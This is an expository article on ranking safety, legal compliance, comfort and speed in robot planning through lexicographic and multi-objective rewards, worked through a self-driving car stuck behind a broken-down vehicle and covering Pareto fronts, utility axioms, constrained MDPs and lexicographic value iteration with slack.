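# Ranking safety, legal compliance and efficiency in robot decision-making: lexicographic and multi-objective rewards

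## Planning with several objectives: the basic model and a worked case

Robots that choose their own actions usually have several objectives. A self-driving car should avoid collisions, obey traffic law, ride smoothly and arrive without much delay, but it will eventually meet a situation in which it cannot do all four. Lexicographic planning settles such conflicts by ranking the objectives. The robot first finds the plans that do best on the top objective, then uses the next objective to choose among those, and so on down the ranking. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only between words that share the first. Some versions let the robot give up a stated amount, called slack, on a higher objective to gain on a lower one.

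The four objectives are standard in driving research. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts the reward functions proposed for self-driving cars into safety, comfort, progress and compliance with traffic rules. Progress means advancing towards the goal, according to *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), and compliance has mostly meant keeping to the speed limit and staying in the lane. Researchers usually then combine the objectives into one number. The 2024 review lists this as a weakness of the field, along with the failure to account for the driving situation.

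### The model

Suppose a car has stopped behind a broken-down vehicle on a two-way road with a solid centre line. It could wait until someone clears the vehicle away. It could cross the line and pass, slowly or fast. It could also squeeze through a narrow gap inside its own lane.

Planning researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give it six parts:

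- $S$, a finite set of states. For the car, a state would hold its own position and speed and whatever it knows about oncoming traffic.
- $A$, a finite set of actions, such as braking or steering left.
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The chance that an oncoming car appears belongs here.
- $R(s,a,s')$, the expected immediate reward for that step.
- $\mu$, a probability distribution over starting states.
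- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. (More general policies may randomise, or take the past into account.) The value of a policy in a state is the total reward that the robot can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; \pi,\ s_t = s\right]$$

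Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward for the next step, $r_{t+2}$ the one after, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about 35% as much.

Because the total is a sum, it splits into the next reward and everything after it. For a policy that picks one action per state, this gives the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\bigl[R(s,\pi(s),s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

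A computer can find values by applying this equation repeatedly until the numbers settle. Most standard planning and learning methods depend on the equation, which holds only if rewards add up over time.

To handle several objectives, a multi-objective MDP keeps the states, actions and probabilities as they were but makes the reward a vector with one entry per objective. The value becomes a vector too, $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s) = (V_1^{\pi}(s), \dots, V_n^{\pi}(s))$. With a single reward, any two policies can be compared in a given state, because one has the higher value or they tie. With vectors, one policy can be better on safety and worse on delay. As Roijers and colleagues point out, the model then doesn't determine which policy is better unless someone adds information about priorities.

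### The broken-down vehicle in numbers

The figures below are invented, and chosen so that the objectives disagree. Lower is better in every column.

| Plan | Collision risk (per million manoeuvres) | Time over the solid line (s) | Jerk (m/s³) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Pass slowly | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Pass fast | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 50 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

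Each row represents a policy, and its entries are costs, which are the policy's values with the sign reversed. If the car gets a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, its expected total reward for safety is minus the probability of a collision. It also gets −1 for each second over the solid line and −1 for each second of delay. Because the manoeuvre ends, the rewards can be summed without discounting.

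Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, fits this model less well. If the column means the highest jerk during the manoeuvre, the Bellman equation above does not cover it, because a maximum is not a sum. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) gives a method for ranking maxima and sums in one priority order. Its example is a robot moving through a confined space, where the tightest spot matters more than a total over the whole route.

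### Which plans can be ruled out without any priorities

Some comparisons need no view about what matters most. A policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for some } i$$

We can add a fifth plan to the table, in which the car hesitates for eight seconds before making a slow pass. It scores 2, 6, 1 and 20. The ordinary slow pass has the same scores in three columns and a shorter delay, so we can reject the fifth plan whatever our priorities.

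Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different definition in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, a paper on planning robot movements under physical limits on motion. In their definition, one plan rules out another only if it is strictly better on every cost. The dithering plan would therefore survive, because of its three ties. The definition from Roijers and colleagues is more useful for ranked objectives because it removes plans that waste time for no benefit.

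The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. All four original policies are on it. Waiting has the lowest risk and the lowest jerk, and the fast pass has the shortest delay. The slow pass is safer than the fast pass or the squeeze and takes 288 seconds less than waiting. The squeeze is dangerous, but it is still on the front because it does better than both passes on the solid line and better than waiting on delay. Dominance rules out only the ditherer, so choosing among the other four requires another criterion.

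One could stop there and let a person choose from the whole front. Roijers and colleagues call this decision support, and argue that people find it easier to pick from actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs in advance. According to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025), which deals with routing several robots at once, the drawback is that preferences enter only after the planner has found its solutions, and have little influence on the search. A driverless car in traffic also has nobody to ask, so it needs a rule for choosing before it sets out.

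### Three rules for choosing

A **weighted sum** multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results, giving $V_{\mathbf{w}}^{\pi} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. If one unit in each of the first three columns adds 1 point and a second of delay adds 0.1, the totals are 31.5 for waiting, 10.2 for the slow pass, 11.5 for the fast pass and 51.8 for the squeeze. The slow pass has the lowest total, so the car passes slowly. Doubling the penalty for being over the solid line, to make the car obey the law more closely, raises the slow pass to 16.2 and the fast pass to 14.5, so the car passes fast. It then spends less time over the line but has two and a half times the collision risk, which the designer probably did not intend.

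A planner can optimise one objective while keeping the others within fixed **limits**. An MDP with such limits on expected totals is called a constrained MDP. Suppose the car minimises delay, subject to a risk of at most 10 per million and at most 4 seconds over the line. Waiting and the fast pass both meet these limits, and the car chooses the fast pass because it has less delay. If the second limit is lowered to zero, only waiting qualifies. Limits impose a kind of priority, because any policy that breaks one ranks below every policy that keeps them all, however well it does otherwise. But improving a limited objective beyond its limit doesn't raise a policy's rank, so a risk of 1 per million counts the same as a risk of 5.

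**Lexicographic order.** Rank the objectives, compare two policies on the first, and go to the next only if they tie. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, write the comparison of two value vectors $u$ and $v$ like this:

$$u >_{\text{lex}} v \iff \text{for some } k:\ u_1 = v_1, \dots, u_{k-1} = v_{k-1} \text{ and } u_k > v_k$$

A lexicographic MDP, or LMDP, is an MDP with a reward vector and a lexicographic order, which compares two vectors by the first entry in which they differ and ignores later entries. In a small example, a robot has four steps in which to move through a few states, some of them risky to leave. From one starting state, the rewards are higher on the right but the left is safer, and the best policy goes left. From another, both directions are equally safe, and the best policy goes right for the reward.

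### What different orders choose

Applied to the table, lexicographic orders give these results:

| Order | If the car can wait | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety first | Wait | Pass slowly |
| Law first, then safety | Wait | Squeeze past |
| Law first, then speed | Squeeze past | Squeeze past |
| Speed first | Pass fast | Pass fast |

In the right-hand column, waiting is impossible, for example because nobody is coming to move the vehicle. Safety, law and speed each have a single best plan among the remaining three, so the top-ranked objective determines the choice and the order of the other two makes no difference.

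When the car can wait, ranking legal compliance first leaves waiting and squeezing past tied, because both spend zero seconds over the line. The second objective breaks the tie. The car waits if that objective is safety, but if it is speed, the car squeezes past at fifty times the risk of waiting.

The order in the second row, law first and then safety, selects the safest plan in the table when the car can wait. When the car cannot wait, the same order selects the most dangerous plan, which carries a risk of 50 per million instead of 2, because that plan avoids spending six seconds over a painted line. A designer who tried this order only where the car could wait would see exactly the behaviour that safety first produces, and would have no warning that the two orders can select different plans.

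When safety ranks first and waiting is possible, the car sits still for 300 seconds instead of losing 12, which lowers its collision risk from 2 per million to 1 per million. A strict order always makes that trade, because any gain on the first objective, however small, outweighs any gain on the second. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call this too rigid because it forbids accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. They use slack to allow such exchanges.

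The oddity arises because ties are rare. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, observe that ranked criteria are most useful for choosing among several optimal solutions. If only one policy is best on the first objective, the other objectives have no effect on the choice. Plans often tie on time spent over a solid line, because every plan that obeys the rule scores exactly zero, but they almost never tie on collision risk, because it is continuous.

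A designer can create ties on purpose. Gábor and colleagues do so in an example where a hungry donkey stands midway between two plates of food. It starves if it stays there to guard both, but if it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other. They cap the first objective, food eaten, at the amount the donkey needs to survive. All policies that keep it alive then tie, and the second objective, having as few plates stolen as possible, breaks the tie. Similarly, if any risk up to 2 per million counted as safe enough for the car, waiting and the slow pass would tie on safety. With speed as the second objective, the car would then pass slowly.

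### Where the idea comes from

Ranked planning grew out of ordinal dynamic programming, which studies how far step-by-step planning can go without a numerical score. Mitten (1974), in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, replaced the score with preference relations, such as a lexicographic order, and gave conditions under which planning stage by stage still yields the best sequence of decisions. Sobel (1975) extended the theory to problems with no fixed end. Gábor and colleagues brought it into reinforcement learning, where a system learns from trial and error. They read Asimov's laws of robotics as a ranked decision problem, and tested their method on tic-tac-toe, with a win or draw as the first criterion and a short game as the second. Against opponents that played at least partly at random, the learner with both criteria won in about 3.3 moves on average, compared with about 4.2 for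 a learner with only the first. It also lost less often, but the researchers attributed this to the second criterion making it try more moves, since a one-criterion learner that they made to explore did about as well.

In this line of work, robots first appear in *Multi-objective decision-theoretic path planning* (Mouaddib, 2004). The paper treats path planning as an MDP with a multi-dimensional value, for cases where a single number cannot easily express what a path is worth. Wray, Mouaddib and colleagues describe that work as using a strict lexicographic order. Their own 2015 model added slack, as well as conditions that let the order depend on the state. They tested it on a car that can drive itself only on main roads. An alert driver gets the faster route, with 10 seconds of slack to favour roads where the car can drive itself, while a tired driver gets the route that requires the least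 manual driving.

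## Weighted sums, limits and strict priority: what each can express

The earlier calculation gave risk a low weight, treating one extra collision per million manoeuvres as no worse than ten seconds of delay. A more cautious designer might penalise the car behind the broken-down vehicle 50 points for each unit of risk (one collision per million manoeuvres), 5 for each second over the solid line, 5 for each unit of jerk and 1 for each second of delay. A unit of risk then counts as much as 50 seconds of delay.

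| Plan | Risk | Solid line | Jerk | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 0 | 2.5 | 300 | 352.5 |
| Pass slowly | 100 | 30 | 5 | 12 | 147 |
| Pass fast | 250 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 285 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 2,500 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 2,513 |

The slow pass still has the lowest total. But 300 of the 352.5 points for waiting come from a forecast of when somebody will clear the road, which can change. The other 52.5 points do not depend on the delay, so waiting becomes the best plan once the expected wait falls below 147 − 52.5 = 94.5 seconds. The car therefore crosses the line if it expects to wait 100 seconds, but not if it expects to wait 90.

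With these weights, saving nearly five minutes justifies an illegal manoeuvre with twice the collision risk, but saving a little over a minute does not. People who favour weighted sums want this kind of trade-off. Anyone can also inspect and dispute the weights.

People who favour ranking dislike the same sensitivity, because whether the car breaks the law and doubles its risk depends on a guess about a tow truck. It also depends on a delay weight that somebody may have tuned for different situations, and doubling that weight lowers the threshold from 94.5 seconds to about 53. A safety-first car waits whether it expects to lose 90 seconds or three hours. This makes it easy to predict, but waiting three hours looks foolish.

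### What a single score assumes

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when preferences under uncertainty amount to maximising the average of a single number. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. "Arrive 12 seconds late with probability 0.999998, otherwise crash" is a lottery. Write $p \succsim q$ when lottery $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $p \approx q$ when the two are equally good. In the form that Shakerinava and colleagues use, the axioms are:

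- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$.
- **Transitivity.** If $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
- **Independence.** For any $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1, $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) q \succsim \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ exactly when $q \succsim r$.
- **Continuity.** If $p \succsim q \succsim r$, then $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \approx q$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

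Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain independence with an example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana and can choose between two coins with the same bias. One gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. You should prefer the coin with the apple, whatever the bias, because both coins give the same chance of chocolate.

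Continuity means that there is always a break-even point. Suppose the car can arrive 12 seconds late, arrive 300 seconds late or crash. There must be some chance of a crash at which the designer is indifferent between a certain 300-second delay and a quick pass that carries that chance but otherwise brings the car in 12 seconds late. With the weights above, a collision subtracts 50 million points, so if only risk and delay count, the break-even chance is about 5.76 in a million.

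The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function $u$ gives preferred lotteries higher numbers and gives each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. Only the zero point and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary.

Somebody who puts safety strictly first has no break-even point, and so rejects continuity. Many people share this intuition in at least some cases. In *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, Stefánsson discusses an example from Luce and Raiffa with three outcomes: a life with a high level of well-being, a very slightly better life, and death. It is hard to name a chance of death worth accepting for the slight improvement.

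Hausner showed in 1954 that, without assuming continuity, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if a *vector* of utilities represents them, where each entry is an expected utility and vectors are compared lexicographically. With one entry, this reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A designer who accepts these three axioms therefore has only two options, a single score or a ranked list of scores.

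The vector $u$ is less fixed than a single utility, because one can replace it with $Au + b$ without changing the order of plans. Here $b$ is any vector and $A$ is a lower triangular matrix (all zeros above the diagonal) with positive numbers on the diagonal. For example, one can add any multiple of the safety score to the speed score, because the planner looks at speed only when two plans tie on safety, and both plans then gain the same amount. Adding some of the speed score to the safety score would change the order.

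### Safety first as an axiom

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries the vector has and what they stand for. Shakerinava and colleagues add a condition that settles both. They suppose that there is an outcome $o^{\dagger}$, which one can read as a critical failure, and call every outcome that isn't equally bad safe. Their Safety First axiom says that for all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

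$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \prec q$$

where $\prec$ means "is strictly worse than". However good $p$ is and however poor $q$ is, the smallest chance of $o^{\dagger}$ makes the $p$ side worse. Among safe outcomes, continuity still holds.

Any lottery then splits into a probability of safety $\alpha$ and a lottery $p$ over safe outcomes. The lottery with the higher $\alpha$ is better, and if the two values of $\alpha$ are equal, the lottery with the better $p$ is better. The utility has two entries, $(0, u'(o))$ for a safe outcome $o$ and $(-1, 0)$ for $o^{\dagger}$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility for safe outcomes.

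One of their examples is a lottery with a 1/3 chance of $o^{\dagger}$, a 1/2 chance of a safe outcome $x$ and a 1/6 chance of a safe outcome $y$. The probability of safety is 2/3. Given safety, $x$ has probability 3/4 and $y$ has 1/4. If $x$ is worth 4 and $y$ is worth 8, the expected reward given safety is 5, and averaging the utility vectors gives $(-1/3,\ 10/3)$. The second entry is 5 times the 2/3 probability of safety. That factor can't affect the order, because the planner compares rewards only between equally safe lotteries. A lottery with a 33% chance of $o^{\dagger}$ and a reward of 0 otherwise ranks higher, because its probability of safety, 0.67, is more than 2/3.

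For step-by-step decisions the researchers add an axiom called memorylessness: which of two futures is better doesn't depend on what has already happened, unless the run is over. If $e$ is the present event, $\tau$ the sequence that follows and the run continues after $e$, the utility becomes

$$u(e\cdot\tau) = \bigl(u_1(\tau),\ (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $r(e)$ is the reward for the present event and $\gamma(e)$ is its discount factor. When the future is uncertain, $1+u_1$ is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. The present reward is therefore weighted by that probability, and a run that ends in disaster earns none of the rewards along the way. The planner needs to track only two numbers per state.

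The axiom supports a strict ranking only between disaster and everything else. Legal compliance, comfort and speed all fall on the safe side of that boundary, where continuity holds and the designer must still weigh them against each other. To rank all four objectives strictly, the designer would have to reject continuity again at each step down and hold, for instance, that even the tiniest chance of spending an extra second over a painted line is worse than any delay. That is much harder to accept than the same claim about a collision. The two-part utility also treats all critical failures as equally bad, so the designer must either class a scraped mirror with fatal crashes or let the car trade it off against time. Shakerinava and colleagues' general theorem allows more than two entries, but someone must then decide what each entry represents.

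### When a large weight does the same job

In a particular problem, a designer can often reproduce strict priority with ordinary weights. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so from a given starting state there is a smallest non-zero difference in safety between any two of them, $\delta$, and a largest difference in the lower-ranked score, $M$. If the weight on safety exceeds $M/\delta$, no gain in the lower score can make up for any loss of safety, and the weighted sum ranks the policies in the same order as strict priority.

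Suppose that only risk and delay count in the worked case. With a weight of $w$ per unit of risk, waiting has a penalty of $w + 300$ and the slow pass has a penalty of $2w + 12$, so the car waits if $w$ exceeds 288. Since a unit is one collision in a million, such a weight treats one collision as worse than 288 million seconds of delay, or about nine years. At $w = 289$ the four plans have penalties of 589, 590, 1,450 and 14,458, which is the safety-first order. If the solid line and jerk also count, at 5 points each, the car waits at any weight above 255.5.

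The argument holds only if the problem is finite and known. If clearing the road might take an hour, the weight has to exceed 3,588. If the car finds a way past that takes 12 seconds and is only a thousandth of a unit riskier than waiting 300 seconds, the weight has to exceed 288,000. A weight that gave strict priority on the test track can therefore fail to give it on the next road. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. Their theory is for designers who want to state priorities before they know where the robot will work. Later sections cover methods for computing such weights and the proof that one set of weights cannot match several priority orders.

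Even in the four-plan problem, the weight reproduces the safety-first order of the plans but not of every gamble over them. Suppose the car waits 98% of the time and squeezes past 2% of the time. Its average risk is 1.98 per million and its average delay is about 294 seconds. A safety-first order ranks this policy above the slow pass, which has a risk of 2 per million and a delay of 12 seconds. A weighted sum agrees only if the weight exceeds roughly 14,100. As the share of squeezes rises towards 1 in 49, where the two risks become equal, the weight needed grows without bound, so no finite weight works for all such gambles. This is why a strict order has no single-number utility. The car would never choose the gamble, though, because always waiting is safer still.

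### Limits compared with strict priority

Suppose the car minimises its expected delay subject to an expected risk of at most 1.5 per million. Of the four plans, only waiting meets this limit, and it delays the car by 300 seconds. But the limit applies to an average, so the car can reduce its expected delay by tossing a coin to choose between waiting and passing slowly. The average risk is then exactly 1.5 per million and the average delay is 156 seconds. No other mixture of the four plans gives a shorter average delay within the limit.

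Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a two-state example of the same effect, which also brings out a stranger one. A robot starts in the left state with probability $\beta$ and otherwise in the right state. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 on the main reward and 1 on the limited reward. On the left it can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn +1 on the main reward and −1 on the limited one. Only the next step counts, and the expected limited reward must not fall below zero. If the robot stays on the left with probability $p$, the limit requires

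$$p \ge \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, the best policy stays with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4 on the main reward. Always staying, the only deterministic policy within the limit, earns half that. With $\beta = 0.6$ the robot should stay with probability 1/3, and with $\beta$ at 0.5 or less it should always move. A robot on the left faces the same choice in all these cases, but the right behaviour depends on how often it would have started somewhere else. For the car, the share of trips on empty roads would affect whether it crosses the line behind this particular vehicle.

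Szepesvári thinks that randomising is hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. The amount of randomising can be small, since some optimal policy randomises in no more states than there are limits. However, the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, and checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

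Replacing the limit with a penalty doesn't solve this either. For the coin-tossing car, the right penalty is again 288 points per unit of risk, which gives waiting, the slow pass and every mixture of the two the same total of 588. Minimising the total therefore doesn't single out the even mixture, and the planner could easily return the slow pass, which breaks the limit, or waiting, which wastes 144 seconds. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* finds that the usual reward functions, which are fixed over time and defined on states and actions, can't express a wider class of problems that includes constrained MDPs.

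The limit of 1.5 goes wrong because it violates the independence axiom, under which adding the same possibility to two plans cannot change which one ranks higher. Waiting ranks above the slow pass at first because the slow pass breaks the limit. If each plan is then mixed with an even chance that the road turns out to be clear, with no risk and no delay, the average risk falls to 0.5 for waiting and 1 for the slow pass. Both are within the limit, so the slow pass now ranks higher because it is quicker. Bowling and colleagues construct a reversal of this kind and show that limits can also violate continuity.

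Strict priority gives up only continuity, and Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the central theorem about ordinary MDPs still holds. Every finite lexicographic MDP with discounting has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. In each state, it takes an action whose value vector is lexicographically greatest. The theorem does not cover the Safety First utility, because the proof assumes a discount factor below 1 for every entry and the probability of safety is not discounted. When a task has a fixed number of steps, the planner can avoid this problem by working backwards from the end.

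Limits and strict priority sometimes give the same result. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach a target beyond an unsafe region. With a penalty for risk, or with a loose enough limit, the best path cuts through the region. With a limit of zero, or with strict priority, it goes around. But if every plan carries some risk, as in the worked case, no plan meets a limit of zero, while strict priority still identifies the safest one.

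### The dispute over scalar reward

Reinforcement learning researchers have been debating a more general claim, Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, a single number received at each step. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the bolder proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. They set aside multi-objective learning, which they say may suit specific applications but doesn't usually generalise, and point out that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

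Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises. No set of weights selects the policies in concave regions of the Pareto front. Suppose that the car could also wait for a gap in the traffic and then pass, with a risk of 1.6 per million and a delay of 200 seconds. No other plan is both safer and quicker. Yet if only risk and delay count, the slow pass beats this plan at every weight below 470 points per unit of risk, and waiting beats it at every weight above 167, so no weight selects it. A designer who set a risk limit of 1.6 and did not let the car choose between plans at random would choose this plan.

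That is a good argument for limits but not for strict priority. A safety-first order never selects the new plan either, because waiting is safer. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. Hausner's theorem confirms this for preferences over all possible lotteries, but it matters less for a robot in a fixed and known environment, where a large weight leads to the same behaviour. They add that a robot that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one that has only received the combined number has to start learning again.

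The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Silver and colleagues say in a footnote that their hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one reward, not about whether rewards can represent all goals. Showing that no scalar reward captures "safety first, then speed" would therefore not refute their main hypothesis. Vamplew and colleagues separately object that even if scalar reward did produce general intelligence, it would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

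Bowling and colleagues worked out when the narrower claim holds rather than judging it true or false. They proved that the usual kind of scalar reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Under this fifth axiom, putting the same step in front of two possible futures scales the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. One of their test cases is a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A scalar reward can capture that balance only if the designer's preferences satisfy all five axioms. Ranking safety strictly first violates continuity, and imposing limits on averages violates independence too.

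Scalar rewards can fail even without competing objectives. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no Markov reward can express, and gave efficient methods for deciding whether a task is expressible. In one example with two states and two actions, the robot behaves acceptably if it takes a different action in each state, regardless of which action goes with which state. A reward for each state and action can't express this, because the right action in one state depends on what the robot does in the other. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their extra axiom. Ranking several rewards by priority does not fix this kind of failure.

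### Minute gains in safety

The main objection to strict priority is that it puts no upper limit on what the robot may sacrifice for a tiny gain in safety. Nine years of delay for each collision avoided may be defensible if the collision is fatal. But suppose that waiting lowered the risk by one in a billion instead of one in a million. A safety-first car would still wait the 300 seconds, which amounts to about 9,100 years of delay per collision avoided. It would also wait for a gain of one in a trillion, which means a thousand times more delay per collision avoided. Differences this small are probably well below the error in any estimate of collision risk, so the car might wait five minutes because of estimation error alone.

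*VNM expected utility theory*, an online essay, gives the harshest reading of the continuity axiom, under which you can't prefer Y to Z unless you would give up a small chance of X to get Y instead of Z. On this reading, a designer who accepts no extra risk for speed doesn't care about speed. Hausner's theorem answers this, since speed can still decide between equally safe plans. But a car's plans are hardly ever equally safe, so the preference would almost never affect what the car does.

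*Value and Unacceptable Risk* raises a problem with repeatedly refusing tiny risks. Each refusal gives up only a small gain, but many refusals can add up to a very large loss, even though the risks avoided might still be tiny in total. Its reply is that a refusal can be reasonable as an isolated decision without being reasonable as a general policy.

A robot's designer can't use that reply, because the designer is writing a general policy. If a fleet of cars meets the broken-down vehicle a million times, always waiting prevents one collision on average and adds 80,000 hours of delay. If waiting reduced the chance of a collision by only one in a billion, the fleet would lose an average of 80 million hours for each collision prevented. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases in which one objective can't be traded for another, and that such cases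 may be less common in practice. Slack is one reply to the objection.

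## Lexicographic planning with slack

A car that strictly ranks safety first acts as though safety were its only objective, because plans almost never tie on collision risk. In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) note that without slack, a planner with ranked objectives of any kind will often return the one policy that is best on the top objective and ignore the other objectives.

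Planners usually compute values only approximately, so their estimates of two equal risks may differ in the eighth decimal place. A strict order would then decide by that difference instead of treating the risks as tied.

Slack lets lower-ranked objectives affect the choice of plan without exact ties on higher-ranked ones. The designer gives every objective except the last a tolerance, $\delta_i$, and the planner takes the objectives in order, keeping each plan that scores within $\delta_i$ of the best remaining plan. For example, the car might rank safety first, then law, comfort and speed, with slacks of 1 per million on collision risk, 6 seconds on the solid line and 0.5 m/s³ on jerk.

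| Objective | Best score among remaining plans | Slack | Worst score allowed | Plans left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 1 | 1 | 2 | Wait, pass slowly |
| Solid line | 0 | 6 | 6 | Wait, pass slowly |
| Jerk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait, pass slowly |
| Delay | 12 | none | 12 | Pass slowly |

The car passes slowly and loses 12 seconds instead of 300. Without slack, waiting would have been the only plan left after the first row.

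Each slack here is the smallest that permits the slow pass, so the car would wait if the slow pass had a risk of 2.01 per million. With slack, the designer can choose the threshold at which behaviour changes, but the change is still abrupt.

Because the planner measures slack from the best available plan, adding an option can change its choice even if it never takes that option. Suppose the car could also turn round and take another road, with a risk of 0.5 per million, a delay of 600 seconds and the same scores as waiting on the other two objectives. The highest risk allowed falls to 1.5 per million, which rules out the slow pass. The car then waits, because waiting is quicker than the detour, and its delay is 288 seconds longer than it would be if the other road did not exist. A fixed limit of 2 per million would not have this effect.

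### Lexicographic value iteration

Comparing whole plans is practical when there are only four, but a robot that makes many decisions in a row has too many possible policies to list. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced their 2015 model with a planning method, lexicographic value iteration (LVI), that applies slack to individual actions instead.

The method starts with the top objective and finds its values by ordinary value iteration, which means applying the Bellman equation repeatedly and taking the best action each time. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it then has

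$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr]$$

which is what the robot can expect on objective $i$ if it takes $a$ now and does as well as possible afterwards. The planner keeps the actions whose score is within a margin $\eta_i$ of the best:

$$A_{i+1}(s) = \Bigl\{a \in A_i(s) : \max_{a' \in A_i(s)} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \eta_i\Bigr\}$$

It solves the second objective with only these actions, discards those that fall too far short on that objective, and continues down the ranking. If the priority order is the same throughout, each round is ordinary value iteration on a smaller set of actions, so it converges to unique values.

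The margin $\eta_i$ applies to one action, while the designer cares about the total loss $\delta_i$. Wray and colleagues connect the two with a worst-case argument. Let $D$ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the final policy falls short of the best value for objective $i$ that the planner found. In any state, the chosen action loses at most $\eta_i$. It then leads to states where the remaining shortfall is at most $D$, which counts for only $\gamma D$ because it comes one step later. Therefore

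$$D \le \eta_i + \gamma D, \quad \text{which gives} \quad D \le \frac{\eta_i}{1-\gamma}$$

Setting $\eta_i = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_i$ keeps the total loss within $\delta_i$ from every state.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a slack of 10 seconds on travel time, each action may lose at most 0.1 second. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it may lose only 0.01 second, and without discounting it may lose nothing. The bound covers the worst case, in which a robot loses the full margin at every step forever, but this doesn't happen on real trips. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that lost the full 0.1 second at each of 20 intersections would use only 1.8 of its 10 seconds after discounting. Wray and colleagues say the bound can be relaxed in practice.

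They tested LVI on road data for parts of ten American cities, in the same study that compared routes for alert and tired drivers. The smallest problem, in Chicago, had 400 states, and LVI solved it in 3.3 seconds on an ordinary processor. The largest, in New York, had 3,608 states and took about four and a half hours. Value iteration on a weighted sum took about four hours there, so ranking the objectives added little time. Across the ten cities, LVI took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as the weighted sum. A graphics processor, which updates many states at once, cut LVI's New York time to under nine minutes. These times come from 2015 hardware, so the comparison between the two methods is more useful than the absolute figures.

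### The trouble with an allowance for each action

Two of the method's inventors, Wray and Zilberstein, found a flaw in it the same year, working with Luis Pineda. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) reports their finding that restricting each action separately can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one within the overall slack.

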